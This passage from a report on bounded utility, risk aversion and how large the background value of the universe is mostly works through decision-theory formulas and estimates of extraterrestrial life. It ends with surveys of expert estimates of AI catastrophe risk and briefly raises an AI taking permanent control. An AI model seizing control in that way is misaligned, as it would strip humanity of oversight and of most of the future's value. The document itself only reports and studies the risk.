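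Russell describes a cap that avoids this problem by dividing the world into regions. One bounded function applies to value nearby, another to value far away, and the utility of the world is their sum. The far part is the same whichever option the donor chooses, so it cancels out even if the donor doesn't know how large it is. This theory satisfies strong separability and dominance, and it doesn't depend on who is acting. It escapes the contradiction with the three lotteries because utility depends on where the lives are as well as how many there are. If a distant galaxy is already close to its cap, no number of extra happy lives there could make up for a large enough loss here, even though the same lives would have counted for much more in our own galaxy.

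The donor's verdict then depends on what counts as "nearby". Let the nearby function be W/(L + W), with L at ten billion. If "nearby" covers only what the donor can still affect, the long shot is worth at most ten lives, as before. If it also covers everyone who has ever lived on Earth, and those roughly 10^11 lives were good, the long shot is worth about 110 lives and narrowly beats the sure benefit. It is hard to see why a boundary in time or space should matter this much morally.

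Tarsney also considers people who care only about their family, village or nation. Even they face a good deal of background uncertainty. A person's uncertainty about how well their own life will go is large compared with what is at stake in most of their decisions, so dominance will often require them to take ordinary gambles with a higher expected value. But it doesn't require them to take the donor's long shot, because that would need a background spread of about 10^11 lives, which is more than any village could supply. Someone who cares about all human beings, past and future, might just reach that spread if they had no idea whether most past lives were good or bad.

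### Where the objections leave the cap

The separability objections are objections to bounded utility itself, but they don't support saving the 100 people. If Wilkinson's premises are right, the donor should be almost risk-neutral, and the astronomical argument works without a large background value. If the premises are wrong because levels of value matter, the main objection to the near-linearity argument also fails. Either way, a donor who applies the function W/(L + W) to the total value of the world cannot use separability to avoid the long shot when B is known to be large.

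Three approaches defeat the near-linearity argument: capping the difference one makes, using a regional cap that leaves out most of the background, and using the exponential function, though the last remains open to the argument from dominance. Only the regional cap respects dominance, keeps both a cap and a floor, and still lets the donor ignore the rest of the universe. However, it implies that a happy life can be worth far less in one place than in another, which is hard to reconcile with the impartial concern for everyone that made the size of humanity's future seem important.

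## How the shape of the utility function decides the matter

The near-linearity argument uses the function W/(L + W), which becomes straighter as the background grows. Some capped functions don't, because a larger background moves the donor to a different part of the curve, which may bend at least as sharply. So people can accept a cap, apply it to the total value of the world and agree about the size of B, but still disagree about the donor's choice.

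### Three ways to approach a cap

Three functions illustrate the possibilities. In each of them W is total value in lives and L is ten billion.

- The hyperbolic function is the familiar W/(L + W). Its absolute risk aversion, A, is 2/(L + W), which falls as total value rises.
- The exponential function is 1 − e^(−W/L). Each extra life reduces its slope by the same proportion, so A is 1/L at every level.
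- The bell-curve function has a slope proportional to e^(−W²/(2L²)), the shape of the right half of a normal distribution. Its A is W/L², which grows with total value.

Utility is nearly linear over stakes well below 1/A. The table gives 1/A, measured in lives and calculated for this report, for two known backgrounds. The first background is roughly the number of people who have ever lived, assuming all their lives were good.

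| Function | 1/A when B = 10^11 | 1/A when B = 10^18 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 5.5 × 10^10 | 5 × 10^17 |
| Exponential | 10^10 | 10^10 |
| Bell-curve | 10^9 | 100 |

With the larger background, a future of 10^16 lives falls within the hyperbolic function's near-linear range. For the exponential function, the same future is a million times 1/A, whatever the background. For the bell-curve function, even the donor's 100 lives are no longer a small change. Saving them would provide 63% of the utility left below the cap, so the donor should prefer saving 100 people for certain to a 60% chance of saving 10^52. This is a good reason to reject the bell-curve function as a moral view, but the function is smooth and has a cap, so those two features are not enough to make utility nearly linear in a large world.

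The exponential function is harder to dismiss, because a known background never changes how it ranks options. No other capped function has this property, because it requires the same A at every level. The result also holds for backgrounds that are uncertain but independent of the choice. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, describe it as well known that an expected-utility agent whose choices ignore independent background risks must have constant absolute risk aversion.

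This answers a question from a forum thread, *How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain*. The poster imagines an immortal altruist who made cautious choices in ancient Egypt and asks whether all the welfare since then should change those choices today. With an exponential function, the added welfare only rescales the utilities, so the choices stay the same. A reply concedes that with other capped functions, the odds at which the altruist should dismiss Pascal's mugger depend on how good the world already is. It adds that this hardly matters because one person is so unlikely to move the whole universe towards its limit, but a donor who tries to prevent extinction is gambling on a change of that size.

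### Choosing a shape

The axioms of expected utility leave the shape open. Tarsney notes that some decision theorists would hand the question to ethics.

Economists usually prefer an A that falls as wealth rises. Franke, Stapleton and Subrahmanyam (2000), in *Standard Risk Aversion and the Demand for Risky Assets*, follow Miles Kimball in treating declining absolute risk aversion as a natural feature of a utility function for wealth. A rich investor can afford a bet that would ruin a poor one. The analogy with the value of a world is imperfect, because the investor's other wealth keeps her comfortable if she loses, whereas happy lives in a distant galaxy do not help the 100 people whom the donor fails to save.

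The exponential function has the advantage of making separate decisions consistent with one another. An agent's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good. For an exponential agent, the certainty equivalent of several independent gambles taken together is the sum of their individual certainty equivalents. Mu and colleagues consider an organisation whose members decide separately about independent gambles. They prove that the combined result is guaranteed not to be stochastically dominated by another only if all the members value gambles by the same rule and that rule is additive in this way.

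The additivity of certainty equivalents under exponential utility has a drawback. With L at ten billion, the donor's long shot has a certainty equivalent of ten lives, so a billion independent copies are worth ten billion lives. The exponential donor would therefore prefer 10^11 lives for certain to all the copies together, even though the copies offer a 63% chance of securing at least 10^16 lives.

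Someone could try to soften this by giving up expected utility theory while still ignoring the background. According to the main theorem of Mu and colleagues, every additive rule that respects dominance is a weighted average of the certainty equivalents of exponential agents with different attitudes to risk, including risk-neutral and risk-seeking ones. Suppose the donor gives half the weight to the exponential function above and half to risk neutrality. The long shot is then worth half of ten lives plus half of ten million, or about five million lives. Any positive weight on risk neutrality makes the rule reckless, because the risk-neutral part of the average grows without limit as the prize grows.

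### A limit on near-linearity

Beckstead and Thomas point out that risk aversion alone doesn't make a utility function bounded. The function also has to flatten quickly enough, which the logarithm does not.

One can say how quickly by looking at W × A(W), which economists call relative risk aversion. Suen (2009), in *Bounding the CRRA Utility Functions*, proves that if this product stays at or below 1 for all values of W above some level x, utility has no cap. The proof takes two steps:

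1. If W × A(W) is at most 1, the slope falls no faster than 1/W. For every W above x, u′(W) is therefore at least u′(x) × x/W.
2. Adding up this minimum slope from W to 2W gives u′(x) × x × ln 2, which doesn't depend on W. Each doubling of total value therefore adds at least that much utility, and enough doublings will exceed any proposed cap.

A capped function must therefore have W × A(W) above 1 at some levels of value beyond any given point. For the hyperbolic function, the product is 2W/(L + W), which exceeds 1 once W exceeds L and approaches 2 as W grows. For the exponential function, it is W/L, which rises without limit. *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* (Arrow and Priebsch, 2014) also connects bounded utility with rising relative risk aversion, which Kenneth Arrow had proposed in 1965.

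When the stake is as large as the background, the Taylor expansion's correction to the straight-line estimate is ½ × B × A(B). Suen's result therefore means that this correction must exceed one half at some very large backgrounds. The expansion is unreliable for corrections that large, but this report derives an exact limit for any capped function whose slope is continuous and never rises.

Because the slope never rises, the utility gained between W/2 and W is at least ½ × W × u′(W). Under a cap, such gains shrink towards zero as W grows, so W × u′(W) must do the same. Beyond any level one picks, this product therefore has a highest point, and B can be the last place where it reaches that height. For every W above B, the slope is then less than u′(B) × B/W. Adding up the slope from B to B + V shows that the gain from V is less than

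u′(B) × B × ln(1 + V/B).

The straight-line estimate is u′(B) × V. For each of these backgrounds, the table gives the largest share of that estimate that any such function can reach. It also gives the share that the hyperbolic function reaches when L is negligible compared with B.

| Stake as a multiple of B | Upper limit for any such function | Hyperbolic function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
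| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

So no choice of bounded utility function can guarantee near-linearity over stakes as large as the background. But the proof doesn't show how large the background must be before near-linearity fails. A function could be linear up to 10^60 lives and level off only after that, and the limit would then be irrelevant to a world with 10^18 lives.

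### Headroom and the decision rule

The donor can prefer the long shot even when utility is far from linear. What matters then is the headroom, K, which is the utility still left below the cap divided by the present slope:

K = (cap − u(B)) / u′(B).

Headroom is the number of extra lives that would use up all the remaining utility if each added as much utility as the first. It equals L + B for the hyperbolic function, L for the exponential function, and about L²/B for the bell-curve function once B is much larger than L.

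The decision rule follows directly. However large its prize, the long shot adds at most p × K × u′(B) to expected utility. The sure benefit adds about s × u′(B), provided s is small compared with 1/A. If the prize is large enough to bring utility close to the cap, the long shot is therefore better when

p > s/K.

For these three functions, any V far above K is large enough. Functions that approach their cap more slowly may require a much larger V.

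The hyperbolic function has a simple rule for prizes of every size. Securing V adds u′(B) × V × K/(V + K) to utility, and the sure benefit adds almost exactly u′(B) × s. Multiplying the first by p, setting it above the second and rearranging gives

p > s/V + s/K.

The first term is the risk-neutral test, and the second is the extra amount required because utility is capped. If K is much larger than V, the second term is negligible and the donor behaves like a risk-neutral one. If K is much smaller than V, the second term is nearly the whole requirement and the size of the future hardly matters.

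For each of these rules, the next table shows the smallest p at which the long shot at a future of 10^16 lives is better than the sure benefit of 100 lives.

| Function | K when B = 10^11 | Smallest p | K when B = 10^18 | Smallest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 1.1 × 10^11 | 9.1 × 10^−10 | 10^18 | 1.01 × 10^−14 |
| Exponential | 10^10 | 10^−8 | 10^10 | 10^−8 |
| Bell-curve | 9.9 × 10^8 | 1.0 × 10^−7 | 100 | 0.63 |

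With the smaller background value, the one-in-a-billion chance just passes for the donor with hyperbolic utility, even though the linear estimate overstates the value of the future by a factor of about 90,000. So a donor with bounded utility will follow the risk-neutral test if their utility is nearly linear over the whole of V, but they can also favor the long shot when it isn't.

A result this narrow depends on the exact curve. The hyperbolic function is the k = 1 member of the family 1 − (1 + W/L)^(−k). For every member, A falls as the background grows, and the headroom is (L + B)/k. Setting k to 2 halves the headroom at the smaller background to 5.5 × 10^10, which makes the long shot worth 55 lives, less than the sure benefit. At the larger background, the same change reduces the long shot's worth by only about half a per cent, to roughly 9.85 million lives.

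The choice of a donor with an exponential utility function does not depend on B in this way, so the argument has to be about L. If L were 10^18 lives instead of 10^10, the exponential function would be nearly linear over a future of 10^16 lives, even in an otherwise empty universe.

### Averaging over an uncertain background

So far the donor has known B exactly. A donor who doesn't know it has to average over the possibilities, and so acts on a new function of the amount x that the choice adds:

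v(x) = E[u(B + x)],

where E stands for the expected value over B. Romer, Kihlstrom and Williams (1981), in *Risk Aversion with Random Initial Wealth*, studied this problem for a person whose wealth is the sum of two independent random amounts. Franke and colleagues call v the derived utility function and express its risk aversion as a weighted average:

effective A = E[u′(B + x) × A(B + x)] / E[u′(B + x)].

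The weights are the slopes of the original function, so the possibilities in which an extra life adds the most utility get the most weight. Suppose again that B is equally likely to be zero or 10^18 lives. A hyperbolic donor who knew that B was equal to its average, 5 × 10^17, would have an A of 4 × 10^−18. The uncertain donor's effective A is 2 × 10^−10, which is 50 million times as high and practically the same as in an empty universe. This is why an even chance of an empty background was enough to keep the sure benefit ahead.

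Uncertainty can make people more or less cautious. Franke and colleagues show that a small background risk with an average of zero raises effective risk aversion if the ratio u‴/u′ falls as W rises, where u‴ is the third derivative. The risk has no effect if the ratio is constant and lowers risk aversion if the ratio rises. The ratio is 6/(L + W)² for the hyperbolic function, 1/L² for the exponential function and (W² − L²)/L⁴ for the bell-curve function. A small background risk therefore makes the hyperbolic donor more cautious and the bell-curve donor less cautious, and it doesn't change the exponential donor's caution.

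Large uncertainty imposes a limit of its own, which a second formula, derived here, makes visible. Let g be the probability density of B. Adding x to the world shifts the distribution of total value by x, so

v(x) = ∫ u(W) g(W − x) dW.

Differentiating and integrating by parts gives v′(x) = ∫ u′(W) g(W − x) dW. Differentiating again gives v″(x) = −∫ u′(W) g′(W − x) dW, because x now appears only inside g. Dividing the second result by the first and changing the sign yields

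effective A = E[u′(B + x) × g′(B)/g(B)] / E[u′(B + x)].

This formula uses the same weights as the first but averages g′/g, the proportional rate at which the density of the background rises. Because an average can't exceed the largest value in it, the effective A is at most the largest value of g′/g, whatever increasing utility function the donor starts with and however sharply it bends. The formula requires a density without jumps and finite expected utilities.

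For a Laplace background with scale λ, g′/g is 1/λ below the centre and −1/λ above it. Every donor facing that background has an effective A of at most 1/λ, so each prefers a long shot to a sure benefit whenever an exponential donor with L equal to λ would. By the decision rule, that exponential donor takes the long shot when p is greater than about s/λ, as long as V is far above λ. This is the Pascalian threshold, up to the small factor that relates the scale to the interquartile range. The headroom rule and the dominance threshold have the same form because every donor facing a wide background has an effective headroom of at least λ.

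### The background as a utility function

In their work on background risk, Mu and colleagues reach the same limit by turning the distribution of the background into a utility function. Let G(b) be the probability that B is at most b. Their test utility function is

u_G(a) = −G(−a).

Adding 1 to this function doesn't change the preferences it represents, and gives the probability that B + a is greater than zero. The function therefore describes someone who cares only whether the world's total value is positive. That person's original utility function is a single step, but uncertainty about the background value B smooths the step into a curve with both a floor and a cap.

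Dominance concerns every level of total value, not just zero. Changing the level only shifts the test utility function sideways, so we can test for dominance by checking whether an agent with that function would accept the gamble from every starting point. Mu and colleagues calculate that this agent's risk aversion at a is g′(−a)/g(−a), and they compare it with the constant risk aversion of an agent with exponential utility in the proof of their theorem about riskiness.

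Any other increasing utility function consists of many small steps. Averaging over B smooths each step into a shifted copy of the test function, so v is a weighted sum of these copies, and its risk aversion can't exceed that of the most risk-averse copy.

The three shapes from the start of the section correspond to three kinds of background. A Laplace background has a test function that is exponential for gains, with constant risk aversion. A normal background has a bell-curve test function, whose risk aversion grows without limit, so normal backgrounds don't produce dominance. A background whose density falls like 1/b² has a hyperbolic test function.

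The final table, also calculated for this report, compares a known background of 10^13 lives with an uncertain one that follows a Laplace distribution centred on 10^13 with a scale of 10^12. L is still ten billion, and each utility function is mirrored below zero, so its floor is as far below zero as its cap is above. In the uncertain case, K is the expected gap between utility and the cap, divided by the expected slope.

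| Function | K with B known | K with B uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 10^13 | 7 × 10^12 |
| Exponential | 10^10 | 10^12 |
| Bell-curve | 10^7 | 10^12 |

When B is known, the donor's one-in-a-billion chance is good enough only under the hyperbolic function. When B is uncertain, it is good enough under all three functions, because s/K is at most 10^−10. Uncertainty makes a donor with the hyperbolic function slightly more cautious, as Franke and colleagues' condition suggests, and makes donors with the other two functions much less cautious.

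For the exponential and bell-curve donors, however, nearly all the change comes from the small chance that the total is close to zero or negative. The chance that it is negative is about one in 44,000, but the functions are so flat near 10^13 that negative totals account for almost all the remaining utility. Almost all the expected slope comes from totals no more than a few tens of billions of lives above or below zero. If these donors were certain that the total could not fall below some positive level, the density of B would jump at that level and the limit on effective risk aversion would no longer hold. The exponential donor's headroom would return to exactly 10^10, and the 100 lives would again be the better choice.

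The comparison also treats the smaller benefit as certain, but the benefits of real charitable projects never quite are. If both options are risky, a gently rising lower tail may not be enough to make the option with the higher expected value dominate. Mu and colleagues prove that this option still dominates if the density of the background changes slowly enough in both directions, as the density of a wide Laplace distribution does.

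## How large the background is beside humanity's future

A donor with the hyperbolic function, W/(L + W), treats humanity's future almost linearly only if the background value, B, is many times larger than the stake, V. Bostrom's figures for V are 10^16 lives if everyone stays on Earth and 10^52 if civilisation spreads through the reachable universe. Whether B is larger than either depends on how many beings have lived and how well, how common intelligent life is, and how big the universe is.

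### Life in Earth's past

About 10^11 humans have ever lived, more than ten for every person alive today. Tarsney and Thomas add the animals. At least 10^11 wild mammals are alive now, and earlier populations were probably no smaller. If one in ten died each year, which is a low rate for most species, the number that have died in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs disappeared is

10^11 × 0.1 × 6.6 × 10^7 = 6.6 × 10^17.

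The same method gives 5 × 10^20 vertebrates, most of them fish, over 500 million years. Tarsney uses slightly higher figures, more than 10^18 mammals and 10^21 vertebrates. Insects would add to these totals if they have any welfare.

These are numbers of individuals, but a capped function of total value takes amounts of value as its input. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested that a mouse might count for a fiftieth as much as a person, in which case the mammals would count for as much as about 10^16 people. Weighting each animal by its lifespan and its number of cortical neurons (people have almost 3,000 times as many as mice) lowers the figure to about 10^13. Tarsney and Thomas think unequal weights conflict with impartiality, but they point out that 10^13 is still 1,000 times the present human population.

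The table compares several candidates for B with both futures. It assumes that the average life in each group was good and keeps L at ten billion. The last two columns give the utility of securing V as a percentage of the straight-line estimate, so a figure near 100% means that utility is nearly linear.

| Background | B, in good human lives | V = 10^16 | V = 10^52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past humans | 10^11 | 0.001% | almost 0 |
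| Past mammals, weighted by neurons and lifespan | 10^13 | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| Past mammals, each counted as one person | 10^18 | 99% | almost 0 |
| Past vertebrates, each counted as one person | 10^21 | 99.999% | almost 0 |
| Civilisations elsewhere in the observable universe | 19 × V | 95% | 95% |
| Civilisations in the whole universe, at its minimum size | 153 × V | 99% | 99% |

The rows about other civilisations assume that there is one for every 20 billion galaxies and that each achieves as much as humanity could. Tarsney and Thomas report that we could reach only about 20 billion galaxies, even in principle. They also report that the observable universe contains about 400 billion galaxies and that the whole universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we can reach.

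Earth's past can therefore make utility nearly linear over the smaller future, but only for someone who gives a mouse or a fish about as much weight as a person. No way of counting animals gives a total close to 10^52, so utility can be nearly linear over the larger future only if other civilisations add to the background. Tarsney and Thomas call the existence of such civilisations entirely speculative.

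Some people would exclude the past from the background, along with everything else outside the agent's causal future. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that 10^12 mammals and 10^14 vertebrates will live over the next century. Most choices will hardly change how many of these animals there are at each level of welfare, so they would still count as background, even if the choice affects which individuals are born. A choice that bears on human extinction is more likely than most to change those numbers.

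### Whether the animals' lives were good

Tarsney and Thomas consider both an animal background, whose average welfare is near zero, and one made up mainly of advanced civilisations, whose average welfare could be anywhere from very low to very high.

A negative total is less of a problem for the long shot than one might expect. The extended function, W/(L + |W|), is as flat far below zero as it is far above. With V at 10^16, the straight-line estimate is about 1% too low when B is −10^18, and about 1% too high when B is 10^18. With B at −10^13, the donor's one-in-a-billion chance is worth as much as saving 20 million lives for certain, twice the risk-neutral figure. This is because success would raise the world's utility from near the floor almost to the cap, while saving 100 people in that world would barely change it.

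The difficult case is a total near zero, where the function is steepest. If 10^18 mammals had lives worth, on average, a ten-millionth of a good human life, they would add only 10^11 to B, no more than past humans do. But a donor who has no idea of the average is closer to risk-neutral than one who is convinced that it is tiny. Suppose the donor considers all values of B between −10^18 and 10^18 equally likely. Adding an amount x to the world then raises expected utility by about x/10^18, whether x is 100 lives or 10^16, so the donor is almost exactly risk-neutral over the smaller future.

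### Whether there are other civilisations

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues where all the other intelligent life was. There are so many stars that even if each had only a small chance of hosting intelligent life, we should see traces of other civilisations. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the puzzle comes from using single best guesses for very uncertain quantities.

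"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation arising at a star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If we use the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine, the chance per star is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations. The probability of finding none is then less than 10^−43. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make the product tiny.

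With realistic ranges, most of the uncertainty concerns the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues give its rate a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Their average estimate is 27 million detectable civilisations in our galaxy, but they also give a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for the fact that nobody has detected aliens raises this chance to between 39% and 85%. Detecting no signals from a sample of 1,000 stars hardly changes the figure, and the largest increase comes from seeing no sign that a civilisation has settled our part of the galaxy.

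Even if we are alone in the observable universe, there could be others beyond it. But the paper's distribution for how common civilizations are is so wide that a much larger universe only slightly lowers the chance that we are alone. By a rough calculation from the paper's inputs, before accounting for our failure to detect aliens, a universe a trillion times as large as the observable one would still have about a 30% chance of containing nobody else.

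Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, reach a similar divide between empty and crowded. They let λ be the rate at which civilisations arise at unoccupied sites, divided by the rate at which existing ones die out. In a steady state, the share of sites that are occupied is

F = λ/(1 + λ).

If we know so little about λ that every order of magnitude is equally likely, the probability density of F is proportional to 1/[F(1 − F)], which is highest near 0 and near 1. F is only near the middle of its range if λ is close to 1, and there is no obvious reason it would be. Kipping and Lewis rule out a nearly full universe because neither the sky nor most of Earth's history looks occupied. But a nearly empty universe can still have plenty of background value. If one star in 10^20 had a civilisation, the observable universe would contain about 400 civilisations.

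### Hard steps and expanding civilisations

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligent life is rare, based on how late humans appeared in the period when Earth can support life. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should have expected to appear earlier. If it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, it will fail to evolve on most planets, and where it does evolve, it will tend to appear late. Carter inferred that our history included one or two "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available. Later writers proposed more, including the origin of life, complex cells and animals.

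Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest there may have been no hard steps. Conditions on Earth may have been unsuitable for complex cells, animals and people until late in its history, in which case we appeared late because geological change is slow. A step may also have happened only once for reasons other than improbability. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter, but if they are right, intelligent life is probably more common and B is probably larger. The dispute continues. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) discusses their model but treats the genetic code and symbolic language as bottlenecks.

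The hard-steps model can also support the view that the universe is crowded. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues use the model, with three to nine steps, to argue that humanity has appeared surprisingly early in the universe's history. They explain this by supposing that "loud" civilisations expand and fill the space around them, so anyone who sees an empty sky must have appeared before that happened.

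Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, drops the hard steps and asks how often someone would have to launch self-copying probes for them to have filled half the universe by now. If the probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light and the first could set out 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one launch for every million galaxies is enough. At almost the speed of light, one for every billion is enough.

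Our empty surroundings are weak evidence against this, since we could only have evolved somewhere the probes had not reached. Some philosophers give extra weight to hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. Kipping finds that this rule most favours a universe that is about 63% full, because it has many civilisations but still leaves room for new ones. The model doesn't specify what the filled regions contain, which could be enormous happy populations or unfeeling machines that add nothing to B.

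### The size of the universe

Astronomers can put a lower limit on the size of the universe but not an upper one. They have found no sign that space curves back on itself, so the whole universe must be at least 7.7 times as large as the part we can observe. Many models of the early universe imply that the whole is vastly larger. The physicist Brian Greene wrote that if we shrank the cosmos to the size of the Earth, the part accessible to us would be much smaller than a grain of sand.

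Tarsney uses this uncertainty to argue that B has the heavy tails that dominance needs. For a finite universe of the simplest shape, a curvature parameter between 0 and 1 determines the size, and smaller values mean a larger universe. Tarsney adopts a prior from the cosmological literature that treats all these values as equally likely. The parameter is proportional to 1/a², where a is the radius of curvature, so the probability density of a falls as a^−3. Volume grows as a³, so the density of the volume falls as

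volume^(−5/3).

A universe at least 1,000 times as large is then only 100 times less likely, whereas an exponential tail would soon fall much faster. No measurement can rule out the tail, because very large finite universes all look flat. To get from volume to value, Tarsney also needs to assume that larger universes don't have much sparser life and that the average welfare could be positive or negative.

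A second argument for heavy tails doesn't use cosmology. Without them, the donor would have to be increasingly confident, as the totals became more extreme, that B falls in one narrow range rather than the range next to it. Nobody has evidence to justify that confidence about totals in the trillions and beyond.

Tarsney commits only to an interquartile range for B of at least 10^9 lives, "and perhaps very much larger", but the donor's one-in-a-billion chance needs a range of about 10^11 lives to dominate.

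### An empty universe or a crowded one

Heavy tails make enormous backgrounds more likely, but the hyperbolic donor still gives most weight to the possibilities in which an extra life adds the most utility. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be nearly empty, with only the 10^11 past humans in the background, or crowded, with B at 10^54. The crowded case then gets about 10^-86 of the weight, so the donor should act as if the universe were nearly empty.

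That makes Earth's past decisive again. The table shows how many lives, saved for certain, would be worth as much as the one-in-a-billion chance. Every row except the last assumes the same 50% chance of a crowded universe.

| Background in the nearly empty universe | V = 10^16 | V = 10^52 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^11 (past humans) | 110 | 110 |
| 10^13 (weighted mammals) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10^18 (mammals, each counted as one person) | 9.9 million | 1 billion |
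| Any, for a risk-neutral donor | 10 million | 10^43 |

The long shot beats saving 100 lives in every row, but only narrowly in the first. The donor is nearly risk-neutral only about the smaller future, and only if each mammal counts as much as a person. The first row also applies to someone who is unsure whether animals count at all and averages over that question in the same way.

Becoming more confident that the universe is crowded hardly helps. If past humans are the only certain background, the crowded universe begins to affect the choice only when the probability of a nearly empty one falls to about 10^−45 for the larger future, and far lower for the smaller one. We do have some reason to lower that probability. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016), by the astronomer Brian Lacki, points out that if intelligent life is extremely rare, we would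 probably not exist in a small universe. Our existence is therefore evidence for a large universe, which has more room for others. But a large universe might still contain no one else, and this argument can't justify a probability as low as 10^−45.

The possibility of a nearly empty universe also undermines dominance. Suppose it has a probability of 40%, and that B in that case follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of ten billion lives, to reflect uncertainty about how good past human lives were. In the other 60%, the universe is crowded, and B has the same centre but a scale of 10^54. The interquartile range of the mixture is about 4 × 10^53 lives, so the earlier rule of thumb, s divided by that range, gives a Pascalian threshold of about 3 × 10^−52.

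This is far too low, because the rule assumes that B has no sharp peak. Tarsney's derivation includes a safer test, which is that the long shot can't dominate unless p is greater than about s times the peak density of B. Here that is

100 × 0.4/(2 × 10^10) = 2 × 10^−9,

which is already twice the donor's probability. Working out the full condition for a future of 10^52 lives gives about 10^−8. The 60% chance of a crowded universe barely reduces the requirement, because almost none of its probability lies near the peak, where the sure 100 lives make the most difference. If the donor were also unsure how to count animals, so that B had a scale of 10^13 lives even in the nearly empty universe, the requirement would fall to about 10^−11 and the long shot would dominate.

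### When the same facts determine V and B

So far V has been the same whether the universe is empty or crowded, but what we learn about one civilisation's prospects should affect what we expect of others. Suppose there are 153 other civilisations and each achieves as much as humanity could. Suppose also that there is an even chance that civilisations can spread through space, which makes V 10^52, or that they can't, which makes V 10^16. In both cases B is 153 times V, and utility is nearly linear over the stake.

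The donor is still far from risk-neutral, even though their utility is nearly linear in each possible world, because they don't know which world they are in. Marginal utility falls with the square of B, so in the spacefaring case the one-in-a-billion chance adds almost nothing to expected utility. The donor values that chance at about 9.9 million lives, as if the larger future were impossible, while a risk-neutral donor would value it at about 5 × 10^42.

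Other links between V and B are possible. Loud neighbours would raise B but might lower V, since they could settle the space that humanity left empty. Civilisations might also tend to destroy themselves, which would make both V and B small. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) leaves open whether the main obstacle to life spreading through the universe lies in our past or our future. Sandberg and colleagues think we can learn very little about our survival from the empty sky. Accounting for it lowers their median estimate for the origin of life by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but lowers their median estimate for how long civilisations last by at most a factor of 2.

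### When others choose as we do

Tarsney requires the background to be independent of the donor's choice, but leaves open whether this means that the choice doesn't affect the background or that it gives the donor no evidence about it. The difference matters if distant agents reason as we do, because under some decision theories each agent should then choose as if choosing for all of them.

In a hypothetical case, 154 civilisations, including ours, each have 10^11 past lives and face a catastrophe that would cut off a future of 10^16 lives. Each has a donor who can either save 100 lives or fund a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing that civilisation's catastrophe. If our donor assumes that the other 153 futures are safe, those futures form a large background, and funding the chance is worth 9.9 million lives.

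If all the donors will make the same choice, those futures are part of the stake instead. The sure option now saves 15,400 lives in total. The value of the long shots depends on whether they succeed together:

- If one shared fact decides whether they all work, there is a one-in-a-billion chance of saving every civilisation. With only past lives as background, this is worth about 15,410 lives, so it is barely better than the sure option.
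- If each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one civilisation survives is 154 times as high. The long shots are then worth about 2.4 million lives.

With enough civilisations, the combined result of independent long shots would be nearly predictable. If a trillion donors each took a one-in-a-billion chance, about 1,000 of them would succeed, and the total would be roughly 10^19 lives, compared with 10^14 from the sure option. The long shots would then be better under almost any capped function that rises with value.

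### Infinite worlds

If the universe is flat and has the simplest shape, it is infinite, and it may contain infinitely many civilisations. The calculations above do not apply directly to that case. If the background contains infinite value and no suffering, total utility is at its cap whatever the donor does, so every option is equally good. If it contains infinite amounts of both happiness and suffering, the total is undefined.

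Tarsney assumes that the correct theory of value can compare infinite worlds sensibly, but notes that philosophers disagree even about how to start building such a theory. He adds that infinite worlds are at least as serious a problem for expected value reasoning as for stochastic dominance. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that if we can affect only a finite part of an infinite world, we might treat the background as having already reached the limit that their theorems describe. Average utilitarianism would then agree exactly with a critical-level view, although we would still have to define the average welfare of an infinite population.

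For capped functions of total value, the implications of the same suggestion depend on how the function approaches its cap. As B grows without limit, the hyperbolic donor becomes risk-neutral and takes the long shot, while the exponential and bell-curve donors still save the 100 people.

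## Whether work on AI risk passes the tests

To apply the donor's tests to real work on AI, we need to estimate how much the work lowers the probability of catastrophe and what the same money would achieve elsewhere. There are many estimates of the danger itself, but few of how much anyone can reduce it, and those few are much less reliable.

### How likely a catastrophe is

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which AI experts estimated how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the chance at 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median rises to 10%, and AI then accounts for most of the catastrophic risk from all causes this century. In the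 institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, which Hadshar describes, experts put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, put it at about 2%.

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), the median AI researcher surveyed in 2023 gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similar, or 10% under one wording of the question. Grace and colleagues, who ran that survey of 2,778 authors, found that between 38% and 51% put the chance at 10% or more, depending on the wording. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is high by comparison, since it covers only the next decade.

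The medians don't show how widely the estimates vary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

These questions also cover different events. Humanity could recover from a catastrophe that killed a tenth of the population. An AI that took permanent control might kill nobody but could still destroy most of the future's value.

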